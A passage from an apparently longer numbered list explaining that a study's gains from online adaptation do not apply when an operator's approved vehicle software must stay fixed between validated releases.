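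8. **The operator has permission to change the model in the way the test assumed.** Suppose online adaptation gains 12 points in a study, but the approved software must stay fixed between releases. The car can't use those 12 points. The operator should expect only the held-out gain of its latest update, and only after that update has passed validation.
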